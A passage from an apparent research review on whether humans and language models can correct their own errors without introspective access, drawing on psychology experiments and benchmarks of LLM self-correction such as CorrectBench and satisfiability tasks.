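| Llama-3.1-70B | 35.0% | 5.4% | 89.3% | 88.2% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 20.7% | 1.4% | 85.8% | 87.6% |

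The system needs discrimination, meaning that it treats right and wrong answers differently. If it flips a tenth of its yes-or-no answers at random, it keeps right answers with probability *k* = 0.9 and corrects wrong ones with probability *r* = 0.1, and its accuracy drifts towards 50%. If it ignores its earlier answer and solves the problem again, *k* and *r* are equal, and its new accuracy is that of the second attempt. This can be an improvement if the second attempt uses more time or a calculator, which would explain the accidental repairs that Li describes. Solving the problem again with the same abilities should not improve accuracy on average.

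The judgment about which answers to revise can come from outside the model. Zhang trained small classifiers to decide whether to ask for a revision, using features of the first answer such as its confidence scores. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the yes-or-no questions fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it revised every answer, but rose to 86.0% when it revised only those the classifier selected. Zhang calls these results exploratory, and the method sometimes failed badly. On a test of causal reasoning, Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy rose from 56.1% to 83.7% when it revised every answer, but did not improve when the classifier chose which ones to revise.

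A system that can tell its right answers from its wrong ones can't correct the wrong ones unless it has better answers. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) splits the rates into detection and repair. A system that flags half of its wrong answers and repairs 40% of those corrects 20% of its wrong answers. If it also flags a tenth of its right answers and changes half of those to wrong answers, it loses 5% of its right answers. These are the rates in the worked example. But if a model never learned an obscure fact about a compound, asking it again will almost never produce the right value. In that case, better detection won't improve accuracy until another source supplies the fact.

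The formula has no term for explanation, so two systems with the same *k* and *r* get the same results, even if one explains its errors correctly and the other confabulates. A correct diagnosis might still help by raising *r*, but any benefit of explanation has to appear in those two rates, which an experimenter can measure.

However, the rates can vary for the same model. Reitich found that they changed with the mix of problems, the information given to the model, and even the order of the same four candidate answers. They may also change between rounds. If the first revision fixes all the easy mistakes, only hard ones remain for the next, and accuracy will stall sooner than the formula predicts.

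### Why detecting an error takes a second signal

In *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, Fleming and Daw (2017) ask how a mind could tell its correct decisions from its wrong ones. In their basic case, a person judges whether something is moving left or right. The brain gets a noisy reading that averages +1 for rightward movement and −1 for leftward, and the person answers "right" if the reading is above zero.

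In a first-order model, the same reading also determines confidence. Suppose the movement is leftward but the reading is +0.3. The person answers "right" and, if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, should be about 65% confident. A reading closer to zero would give a confidence closer to 50%, but no reading could give less than 50%, because any reading that favoured "left" would have made the person answer "left". The person can therefore be unsure but can never conclude that they chose wrongly.

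If a second reading is −1.3, the two together make rightward movement only 12% likely, so the person can now tell that the answer was probably wrong. Fleming and Daw call this a postdecisional model, because the new evidence arrives after the choice.

In the more general second-order model, a choice and the confidence in it depend on separate, partly correlated readings. The process that rates the choice has no access to the reading behind it. It works out how likely the answer is to be right from its own reading, the answer given, and a rough estimate of each reading's reliability, just as it would for somebody else's answer. In one simulation, confidence is about 70% even when this second reading is exactly zero, because the person's choices are usually right. The model detects the most errors when the second reading is accurate and only weakly correlated with the first. If the two are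 equally noisy and perfectly correlated, they amount to one signal and the model can't detect errors.

First-order confidence can still serve as an error signal on its own. Low-confidence answers are more often wrong, so it can show which answers to check. With more than two options, it can even show that an answer is probably wrong. A system might give its answer a 40% chance of being right and the alternatives 35% and 25%, but it would still have no reason to switch. In a language model, the obvious first-order signal is the probability of the tokens it chose. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of a separate signal.

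Such a second signal contains much less information than an accurate account of how the answer came about. In Fleming and Daw's model, the rater estimates roughly how strong the evidence behind the choice was, but has no information about the steps that led to it. The rater does rely on beliefs about its own reliability, but in their simulations, errors in those beliefs made confidence too high or too low overall, which is a different fault from being unable to tell right answers from wrong ones.

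The signal provides a reportable sense of error if the system can state its confidence. The calculation would be the same if its result triggered a revision without being reported. On the weakest reading, any second signal inside the system is by definition an internal error signal. It is less clear whether this signal counts as introspection, because judging another person involves the same calculation. Under the privileged-access test of Song and colleagues, it would count only if the system could judge its own answers more reliably than an outsider using no more computation.

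### What access to the internals saves

Access can greatly reduce the work of correcting errors even when it isn't necessary. Neural network training is the clearest example. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and large language models have billions of them. To reduce an error, the training software needs the gradient, which is how fast the error changes as each parameter changes.

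Suppose a network has two parameters, 3 and 4. It multiplies its input by 3 and the result by 4, so an input of 2 becomes 6 and then 24. The right output is 20. Training commonly measures error as half the squared difference between the actual and right outputs, which here is 8.

Someone who could see only the outcome would have to change one parameter at a time and measure the error again. Raising the first parameter from 3 to 3.001 raises the error from 8 to about 8.032, so the error grows about 32 times as fast as the parameter. Finding the figure for the second parameter takes another run, so a system with a billion parameters would need a billion runs.

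Backpropagation, the standard method, uses the values inside the network. The output is 4 too high. The second parameter multiplied a 6, so its gradient is 4 × 6 = 24. The first parameter multiplied a 2, and the result was then multiplied by the second parameter, which is 4, so the first parameter's gradient is 4 × 4 × 2 = 32. A single backward sweep finds every gradient and takes roughly as much computation as two ordinary runs. Including the initial forward run, the total is about three runs, however many parameters there are.

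One shortcut uses outcomes alone. It changes all the parameters at once in a random direction and checks whether the error falls. Each trial takes little compute, but the resulting estimate of how to change the parameters is so noisy that matching backpropagation generally takes roughly as many trials as there are parameters. Fewer trials are enough if only a few directions affect the error much. Engineers can also combine the two approaches. When they use reinforcement learning to train models to correct themselves, the score depends only on the outcome, but backpropagation computes how to change the parameters.

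The training software reads the network's internals, and the network need not represent or report anything about them, so none of this is introspection by the network. Reading the internals removed the need to search for what to change, but it did not reveal that 24 was wrong, because the target of 20 came from outside.

A system that could inspect its own steps might save work in a similar way. Suppose a test shows that the result of a 100-step calculation is wrong, and suppose that any mistake makes every later result wrong too. The system can find the first mistake in at most seven checks by testing the result halfway through, then halfway through the part that must contain the mistake, and so on. If it could see only the final result, it might have to try changing each of the 100 steps in turn. But when the steps are written out in a chain of thought, any other reader can run the same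 search.

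## Evidence from people who correct errors they cannot explain

A typist who hits the wrong key deletes the letter and types the right one, usually without knowing why the mistake happened. Psychologists have long studied how badly people explain their own behaviour and how well they correct it, but mostly in separate experiments. The few experiments that measured both provide the most direct evidence on whether correction needs introspective access.

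### Mistaken reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, report the sock study that Kornblith cites, though it used nylon stockings. The 52 passers-by chose the right-most of four pairs almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested that it had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Learning the pair "ocean–moon" made students more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such pairs, the share of target answers doubled from 10% to 20%. Students could recall nearly all the pairs, but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about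 a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect, but these reports didn't match the pairs' actual influence. For some words nobody reported an effect, and for one word more than twice as many students reported an effect as the pair could have influenced.

People also reported being influenced by things that had no detectable effect on them. Students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact, yet 86% of the students who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who read the version without the passage predicted almost the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain themselves mainly with general theories about what causes what, which an outsider could apply equally well. On their view, even a correct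 explanation usually comes from such a theory, which happens to be right in that case.

In one experiment they review, by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, students who felt free to refuse wrote essays against their own opinions, and their opinions moved towards what they had written. When the experimenters asked what they had thought a week earlier, the students gave their new opinion as their old one. This shows that people can revise a view without noticing, which counts against the idea that revision always involves comparing an old belief with a new one. The change wasn't a correction, though, since nothing suggests that the new opinions were better.

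### How far the mistakes go

Nisbett and Wilson admitted several weaknesses in their studies. The hidden influence may have been only one of several causes, so a student who credited the Tide box may have named a more important one. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because it sounded silly. The researchers had also picked situations in which they expected participants to be wrong, although they predicted what would have an effect no better than the participants did. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) adds that Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research was selective, and that participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters wanted.

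*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the more basic objection that the stocking study asked about the causes of a decision, whereas introspection is supposed to reveal the decision process. A shopper might know that they felt each fabric and compared the seams without knowing that position had biased the comparison. This is a fair limit on what the study shows about introspection, but it matters less for correction, because someone looking for the source of a bad choice would need to know about the bias.

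More recent work finds much better self-knowledge in some decisions. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) studied choices between options that differ in several ways, such as homes to rent. In five studies, they inferred how people had weighed the options from the choices they made, and compared this with how people said they had done it. They found that people were often right, and were more accurate than informed observers, which is hard to explain if people were only applying a general theory. So confabulation is common in some tasks but not in others, and a person who corrects an error may have some idea what went wrong.

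### Defending a choice one did not make

Group averages can show that position influenced shoppers, but not that any particular shopper's explanation was false. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complained that no research programme had continued Nisbett and Wilson's work, despite its fame. Their method, choice blindness, was meant to continue it by identifying false explanations one at a time.

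In the original experiment, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it.

Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed something raises the figure to at most 26%. The faces were often quite different, but similarity had no effect on detection. Even with dissimilar faces and unlimited time to choose, people noticed no more than 27% of the swaps at the time.

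Independent raters found the participants' explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some were certainly false. For example, a participant who had picked a blonde woman might give dark hair as the reason. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards confirmed the effect was real, which counts against the possibility that people noticed the swap but were too polite to mention it.

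On error correction, this experiment is evidence against the view that people can do without self-knowledge, though writers often cite it in support. Most participants never noticed that they had the wrong photograph, so they didn't hand it back, and these same participants gave false explanations of their choice.

Some of the explanations described the original face. One participant who was holding a photograph of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled. Information about the real choice still shaped their answer, but it didn't make them notice the swap. In the terms introduced earlier, they contained and used the information, but it was not available to them when they judged whether anything was wrong.

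Help with introspection may make people better at detecting the swap. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings*, repeated the procedure, but for some choices an expert interviewer helped people describe how they had chosen. With this help, people detected the swap in 80% of cases. This is some of the best evidence that introspection can improve error detection, but better memory could also explain the result. A person who spends longer describing a choice also spends longer thinking about the face, and remembering the face better would be enough to expose the swap.

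### What typists report and what their fingers do

Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump (2010) separated the errors people make from the errors they see. In *Cognitive Illusions of Authorship Reveal Hierarchical Error Detection in Skilled Performance*, skilled typists typed words shown on a screen, and their typing appeared below. The computer secretly corrected some of their mistakes and inserted mistakes into some words they had typed correctly. The experimenters measured typing speed and asked the typists whether they had typed each word correctly.

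| What the typist typed | What the screen showed | What the typist usually reported | Typing just afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct word | Correct word | Correct | Normal speed |
| Error | Error | Error | Slower |
| Error | Correct word | Correct | Slower |
| Correct word | Error | Error | Normal speed |

The typists' reports mostly matched what appeared on the screen. Typists took credit for words that the computer had corrected and blamed themselves for errors that it had inserted. Their fingers slowed down only after errors they had actually made. In one version of the experiment, Logan and Crump told typists that the computer might interfere, and typists still tended to take credit for its corrections.

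Logan and Crump explain this with two loops of control. An outer loop turns the text into words and checks the result on the screen. An inner loop turns the words into keystrokes and checks them by the feel of the fingers. The inner loop's check resembles the separate second signal in Fleming and Daw's model, except that here the signal affected behaviour while the typist's verdict followed another source. The typist is also close to Agolli's dissociated agent, which acts on an error signal that its self-assessment doesn't use.

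However, typists can report this signal to some extent. In *Performance Break-down Effects Dissociate from Error Detection Effects in Typing* (Kalfaoğlu and Stafford, 2014), 19 people typed 100 sentences with their hands covered and no view of what they had typed. Earlier studies had shown that typists in this position can signal most of their errors almost at once, although they usually have little idea which letter they are typing. So the feeling in their fingers can give typists a sense of error that they can report. In Logan and Crump's experiment, this feeling probably conflicted with the screen, and typists believed the screen, which is normally the better guide to what they have typed.

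Slowing down also leaves the wrong letter uncorrected. At best, it prevents the next error, and even that is doubtful. Kalfaoğlu and Stafford cite Crump and Logan's *Prevention and Correction in Post-Error Performance* (2013), whose data from 800 typists showed no evidence of a sustained effort to avoid more errors after making one. Adkins, Zhang and Lee's *People are more error-prone after committing an error* (2024) likewise notes that accuracy typically doesn't improve after a mistake, even though people slow down. The safest conclusion from Logan and Crump is that some part of the typist detected errors that the typist denied making.

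Typists constantly press backspace and type the right letter without being able to say how the finger slipped. This is a clear example of correction without the most demanding kind of introspective access. It is weaker evidence about the less demanding kind, because Kalfaoğlu and Stafford treat a backspace as the sign that the typist was aware of the error. Their method therefore could not detect a correction made without awareness.

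### Correcting errors without noticing them

Eye movements provide better evidence that people can correct errors without noticing. In *Error-related brain potentials are differentially related to awareness of response errors* (2001), Sander Nieuwenhuis, Richard Ridderinkhof and colleagues asked people to look away from a signal that appeared at one side of a screen. The eyes tend to jump towards such a signal by reflex, often without the person realising. After each attempt, participants said whether they had made this mistake.

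When people looked the wrong way without noticing, they almost always corrected themselves by looking the right way, and they did so faster than when they noticed the mistake. They then said that nothing had gone wrong, so this looks like self-correction without a reportable sense of error.

There are two reasons for caution. The unnoticed movements were smaller, so they may have been easier both to miss and to reverse. The brain may also have been preparing the right movement all along and finished after the reflex. The second movement would then have replaced the first without any error being detected. Something similar may happen with hand movements, since in some experiments signs of a correction appear in the brain before its best-known electrical response to errors.

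The error-related negativity is a brief change in voltage over the front of the head very soon after a mistake. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues found a sizable one whether or not people had noticed the error. A later response, the error positivity, was much larger for noticed errors. They concluded that the brain monitors errors in two ways, and that only the later one is linked to awareness.

Other researchers disagree about the early response. Jan Wessel, Claudia Danielmeier and Markus Ullsperger, in *Error awareness revisited* (2011), found that it was larger when people noticed their errors. Kalfaoglu, Stafford and Milne, in *Frontal theta band oscillations predict error correction and posterror slowing in typing* (2017), found that a rhythm in brain activity over the front of the head predicted whether typists would correct an error. They treated the debate over what such signals reveal about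 awareness as still open.

Awareness of an error comes in degrees, but experimenters often ask for a yes or a no. Someone who faintly suspects that they looked the wrong way may still answer no. If the early response grows with the strength of that suspicion, a study with few doubtful cases could easily miss the relationship. A person's denial therefore doesn't prove that they had no sense of error, though it is better evidence than the lack of a report from someone who wasn't asked.

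### When a correct account loses

Pietro Mazzoni and John Krakauer (2006) accurately described an error to people and gave them a strategy that corrected it, but the strategy later failed. In *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation*, participants moved a cursor towards targets arranged in a circle. The computer then rotated the cursor's path by 45 degrees anticlockwise, so a movement straight at a target missed. The experimenters explained the rotation and told participants to aim at the next target clockwise, which was 45 degrees away.

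It worked immediately. Over the following attempts, though, participants began to miss again, by more and more.

The reason is that the brain was correcting a different error. If the real target is at 0 degrees, a participant following the strategy aims 45 degrees clockwise, and the rotation brings the cursor back to 0, which is a hit. But the part of the brain that controls movement expects the cursor to go where the hand is aiming, and the cursor goes 45 degrees to one side of that. So this part of the brain gradually shifts the hand further clockwise. Once it has added 10 degrees, the hand moves at 55 degrees and the cursor lands at 10, missing the target. Participants didn't choose this adjustment, and it happened about as fast as it does in people who have no strategy.

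This unconscious adjustment is normally very useful. On its own, it would have brought the cursor closer to the target without anyone needing to understand the rotation, but combined with the strategy it made performance worse. An internal error signal can drive correction without introspective access, but it corrects whatever mismatch it measures, which may not be the one that matters.

Most of the participants' knowledge was also not introspective. They knew about the cursor because the experimenters had told them, but they did not know that their own movements were adjusting. Knowing this might have let them compensate from the start, though they could also compensate by watching where the cursor landed. In *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning* (2011), Jordan Taylor and Richard Ivry continued the task for longer, and participants eventually changed their aim enough to offset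 the growing misses.

### A brain that corrects itself from the outside

Surgeons have treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the brain's two hemispheres. Each hemisphere receives what the eyes see on the opposite side. In most people the left hemisphere controls speech, so these split-brain patients can often name an object on their right but not one on their left.

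Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux describe the best-known case of invented reasons in *The Integrated Mind* (1978). They showed a patient's left hemisphere a chicken claw and his right hemisphere a snowy scene, and asked him to pick related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. The shovel went with the snow, but his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had not seen it. He said the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

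The same kind of patient can correct a wrong answer with help from the hemisphere that can't speak. In *The Split Brain in Man* (1967), Gazzaniga reports flashing a red or green light to the right hemisphere and asking the patient to name the colour. At first the patients could only guess. They did better when Gazzaniga allowed a second guess. A patient who guessed wrongly would frown, shake their head, and say they had meant the other colour. Gazzaniga's explanation is that the right hemisphere had seen the light, heard the wrong guess, and produced the frown, which the left hemisphere took as a cue to change its answer. Researchers call this cross-cueing.

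If he was right, the patient corrected the answer but gave a false account of the correction, because the speaking hemisphere had not meant the other colour. Whether the correction counts as intrinsic depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. It was intrinsic to the whole patient, since no one else had said that the guess was wrong, but the speaking hemisphere relied on external feedback through the muscles of the patient's own face and neck.

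Cross-cueing can carry more than one bit of information. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which a patient's right hemisphere saw a digit and the patient guessed it aloud. After each wrong guess, the patient's left hand pointed up or down to signal a higher or lower number, until the patient said the right one. Another patient, LB, could name digits from 2 to 9 that only his right hemisphere had seen, but took longer for the larger ones. *Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues) reports that LB said he counted silently until a number "stood out". He knew what method he was using but apparently didn't know what made the right number stand out.

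Researchers disagree about how divided these patients are. Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two of them in 2017 and found that they could report whether and where something had appeared, with either hand or in speech. Pinto's group concluded that perception is split but the patient is still one conscious agent (Rosen, 2018, *One Brain. Two Minds?*). Volz and colleagues reply that patients have had years to develop cues too small for an observer to see. They add that either hemisphere can guide simple pointing with either hand, and that deeper connections, which the surgeons left intact, may carry rough information about location. They think the right hemisphere has a separate stream of consciousness.

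De Haan and colleagues, who include researchers from both camps, agree that the evidence doesn't settle the question. They also suggest that the patient in the digit game may have known the number all along but had trouble saying it, and that pointing only helped them find the word. If so, the game was one person's way around a speech problem, and it provides little evidence about correction without access.

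### Seeing oneself on video

Some people who lose movement on one side after a stroke don't believe they are paralysed. In *Self-observation reinstates motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* (2009), Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues describe a woman, LM, who firmly denied that her left side was paralysed. They filmed her during an examination and showed her the recording. She recognised at once that she was paralysed and didn't go back to denying it.

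LM's mistake was about herself, so she could hardly have corrected it without gaining some self-knowledge. But she gained it from evidence available to anyone else in the room, much as Shoemaker's George learns about his own beliefs. Being able to see her arm during the examination had not changed her mind. Fotopoulou and colleagues suspect that the video helped because it showed her from the outside, and after the event, when she was no longer trying to move. This was a single case, and many patients recover awareness over time without a video, but the suddenness of her change makes coincidence less likely.

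### What awareness adds

People can quickly correct an error without noticing it and still be no better prepared to avoid the next one. In the eye-movement study, people slowed down after the errors they noticed but not after the ones they didn't notice. The lack of slowing matters little if slowing down doesn't make people more accurate, but noticing an error also lets a person ask why it keeps happening or choose a new approach.

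A deliberate strategy can correct a large error much faster than unconscious adjustment. In *Explicit and Implicit Contributions to Learning in a Sensorimotor Adaptation Task* (2014), Taylor, Krakauer and Ivry had people say where they were aiming before each movement of a rotated cursor. They subtracted the stated aim from the actual movement to measure the unconscious adjustment separately. People changed their aim a lot early on and then less as they got closer to the solution, while the unconscious adjustment grew slowly and steadily. They could report accurately what they were trying to do, and this probably helped them solve the problem quickly. But the experimenters had asked them to think about their aim, and people may rely on strategy less when nobody asks.

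In *Errors Committed With High Confidence Are Hypercorrected* (2001), Brady Butterfield and Janet Metcalfe asked people to answer general-knowledge questions and rate their confidence in each answer, then showed them the right answers. Surprisingly, on a later test, people were more likely to have corrected the errors they had made with high confidence than those they had made with low confidence.

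This hypercorrection effect is partly evidence against the need for access, because a person who is sure of a wrong answer has no sense that it is wrong, yet corrects it particularly well when someone supplies the right one. But the effect also suggests that access is useful. One explanation is that people compare the feedback with their confidence, are surprised when the two clash, and pay more attention. Butterfield and Metcalfe's *The correction of errors committed with high confidence* (2006) supports this explanation by showing that people were more likely to miss a faint tone if it sounded while they were learning that a confident answer was wrong. If the explanation is right, a record of how sure they were helps people remember the correction, even when their confidence was misplaced.

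The other main explanation, which doesn't depend on such a record, is that people tend to be confident about subjects they know well, so they may already half-know the right answer. In *People's Hypercorrection of High-Confidence Errors: Did They Know It All Along?* (2011), Metcalfe and Bridgid Finn found that people were better at picking the right answer on a second try, before being told it, if they had been confident in their error. Both explanations could be true. In *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return* (2011), Andrew Butler, Lisa Fazio and Elizabeth Marsh found that the advantage in correcting confident errors was still there a week later. But when people had forgotten the right answer by then, they were more likely to repeat the old mistake if they had once been confident of it.

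### Short corrections and long reasoning

In nearly all of these experiments, the repair was easy once some process had detected the error. The typist already knew the right letter, a patient who had guessed red had only green left to try, and the quiz participants could read the right answer. The main exception is the rotated cursor experiment, where people had to work out a new aim, but they could see after every attempt how far they had missed and in which direction. None of these people had to find the faulty step in a fifty-step argument.

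Emmanuel Trouche, Petter Johansson and colleagues studied reasoning more directly in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). People solved short logic problems and gave an argument for each answer. They then judged arguments about the same problems that were presented as other people's, though one was their own. Among those who didn't recognise it, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected the argument they had given a few minutes earlier. They rejected it more often when their original answer had been wrong, so they were not just rejecting arguments indiscriminately.

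These people found faults in their own reasoning while believing it was someone else's. They didn't need introspective access because they could read the argument on the screen, and thinking of it as their own had apparently made them less critical. But the arguments were only a few lines long, so there were few places to look for a mistake.

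## Behavioural tests of models correcting themselves without outside help

The simplest test of intrinsic self-correction is to ask a language model a question, ask it to check its answer, and compare its accuracy before and after the check. Early experiments of this kind reported large gains, but many of these depended on help that the experimenters supplied but did not count as help.

### Where the early gains came from

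Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated several of these experiments. In the originals, a script compared each answer with the answer key and requested a revision only when the answer was wrong. With the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of common sense rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Without the key, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, and its accuracy fell to 38.1% after one revision. GPT-4's accuracy fell less, from 82.0% to 79.5%.

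Using the answer key to decide which answers to revise kept the correct ones from being changed. On a multiple-choice test, a request to revise also ruled out the option already chosen, so even random guessing would correct some of the wrong answers.

Other gains came from revising a poor first attempt. In one earlier experiment, models had to write text containing a set of required words, but the prompt for the first draft gave less information than the prompt for the revision. Revision raised the score from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and the same revision procedure lowered the score to 75.1%.

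Revision also gives a model extra attempts, which can help without any self-criticism. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers to school mathematics problems. The debate reached 83.0% accuracy using nine responses in total, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote among nine separate answers.

Kamoi and colleagues found the same faults in much of the literature. They concluded that no study had shown a model correcting itself through prompting alone, except on tasks where checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model that has listed some politicians born in New York can check each name by asking itself where that person was born.

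### What newer models do when asked to revise

More recent results are mixed. Zhang tested 29 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, though not every model did every task. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics, and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. Zhang also tried five wordings of the revision request on the reading questions with 11 of the models, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral wording lowered it the least. Wordings that pushed the model harder to change its answer turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

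Asking for more self-criticism may not help. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that longer self-correction correlates with lower accuracy in small models, but hard problems could cause both.

Weak first attempts can still make revision look more effective than it is. In Zhang's tests, revision raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on school mathematics from 17.4% to 43.0%. However, *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), which introduces the benchmark CorrectBench, reports that the same model scored 81.6% on its first attempts at a sample from the same set of problems. Something in Zhang's set-up probably lowered the first-attempt scores, and revision recovered only part of the loss.

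CorrectBench compares 11 correction methods on common sense, mathematics and programming, using about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. In one method, Self-Refine, a model criticises its answer and then rewrites it. Averaged over the models tested, Self-Refine raised accuracy on school mathematics from 86.5% to 91.7%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning in a single attempt did just as well, at 92.0%. On harder competition mathematics, Self-Refine raised accuracy from 75.1% to 81.8%, while asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 72.6%. Extra reasoning in the first attempt therefore can't explain every gain.

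The largest gain, on a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA, is the least convincing. Self-Refine raised accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%, but the questions have four options, so random guessing should get 25%. An initial score below that suggests a problem with something other than science, such as the format of the answers.

CorrectBench tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Chain-of-Verification, a method in which the model writes questions to check its own answer, answers them, and then revises. On the three hardest datasets, the model fixed 40.8% of its wrong answers and ruined 7.5% of its right ones. According to the revision formula, a model with those rates would improve if its initial accuracy were below about 84%. This is intrinsic self-correction on a fairly broad set of questions, and it is better than the early failures would have suggested. However, Reflexion, a method that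 normally uses outside tools, lowered average accuracy on school mathematics by 18.8 points when used without them.

DeepSeek-V3 gained little from any of this. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* attributes the small gain to the model's training, which passed on a reasoning model's habits of checking and reflection. If so, the model was already correcting some errors before it gave its first answer, and a comparison of first and second answers would miss those corrections. It would also miss any corrections a model made before writing anything.

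### Tasks on which revision helps

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) chose tasks on which they expected revision to work. In the clearest example, satisfiability, a model receives a list of conditions, such as "A is true or B is false", and has to choose true or false for each letter so that every condition holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires reading down the list.

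| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share of wrong answers fixed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 58% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 100% |

Revision turned a right answer into a wrong one on at most 2.1% of the puzzles. The model needs only the text to run this check, not information about how it chose its first solution.

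Part of the gain may still come from the instructions. The first request asked for a solution that satisfied every condition, but only the second told the model to go through the conditions one by one. Stav and colleagues say they made sure the second request added no new information about the task. A method for checking isn't information about the puzzle, but it could have improved the first answer if the first request had included it. The researchers also didn't compare revision with several independent attempts, so it's unclear how much the models gained from seeing their earlier answers.

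On other tasks, a model's score can rise even when revision changes most of its right answers to wrong ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. It got 22 right at first and 27 right after revision. It had corrected 22 wrong answers, but it had also changed 17 of the original 22 right answers to wrong ones. A model that keeps so few of its right answers seems to be mostly guessing again.

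Stav and colleagues also looked at 23 kinds of problem in the benchmark BIG-Bench Extra Hard. They had two other language models rate how easy the answers were to check and how much reasoning each kind of problem needed. Gains from revision were larger where answers were easier to check (a correlation of 0.65) and where the problems needed more reasoning (0.54). Averaged over the five models, revision raised scores by 16.2 points on logic-grid puzzles and 12.7 on calculations with times and dates. It lowered them by 4.3 points on film recommendations and 3.4 on recognising sarcasm.

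This makes sense if models revise by rereading. A calculation mistake shows up in the text, for example as a line that doesn't follow from the one above, but a bad guess about which film someone would like leaves nothing to find. The model then has no better basis for its second answer than for its first. Ease of checking doesn't fully explain the gains, because the logic-grid puzzles were rated below average for it and still gained the most.

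A model can also revise too readily. In the word-association game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in 98.7% of turns when asked to reconsider, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889.

### Which step fails

Li measured separately how well models detect, locate and repair their own errors, and concluded that stronger models fix a smaller share of them, a pattern Li calls the Accuracy-Correction Paradox. DeepSeek-Chat got 94% of the mathematics problems right but fixed 16.7% of its errors, compared with 26.8% for GPT-3.5 and 29.1% for Claude 3 Haiku.

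The evidence for this trend is weak. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and fixed five of them. Three more repairs would have put it level with GPT-3.5, and the 95% confidence interval for its correction rate runs from 6% to 35%. The sample of three older models is also very small. In the satisfiability results above, stronger models mostly fixed a larger share of their errors, although Gemini 3 Pro had only about seven to fix.

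Li suggests that stronger models make "deeper" errors, such as misunderstanding the problem, while weaker ones make more arithmetic errors. Arithmetic accounted for 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's. But the models classified their own errors, so these figures are weak evidence for a claim about self-correction. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found in six leading models that a model's explanation of its error can be inconsistent with its accuracy and confidence in other sessions. Li's result also has a simpler explanation. A model that solves 94% of the problems fails only on the hardest ones, so a second try is less likely to succeed, regardless of how well the model can correct itself.

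Li also asked the models to locate their errors and then gave them those locations as hints. GPT-3.5's repair rate dropped from 26.8% to 15.5%, and Claude's from 29.1% to 12.8%. Li writes that the hints hurt every model, but DeepSeek's repairs rose from five to eight out of 30. The rates probably dropped because many of the hints were wrong. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2024) reports that models can often repair an error when someone else gives them its true location. Being wrong about where an error lies can be worse for a model than having no location, because it keeps working on the wrong step.

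Repeated attempts helped the weaker models much more. With up to three rounds of checking and solving again, GPT-3.5 fixed 67.9% of its errors and Claude fixed 60.8%, even though Claude was poor at detecting them. DeepSeek fixed only 20.0%. Like Li's other repair rates, these don't count right answers that the models changed to wrong ones.

#### Reasoning in separate steps

A model may locate its errors better if it reasons in clear steps. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had models write one thought at a time, each a single observation, calculation or deduction. If the final answer failed a check, the model had to name the first thought with an error. The software then deleted that thought and everything after it, and the model continued from there.

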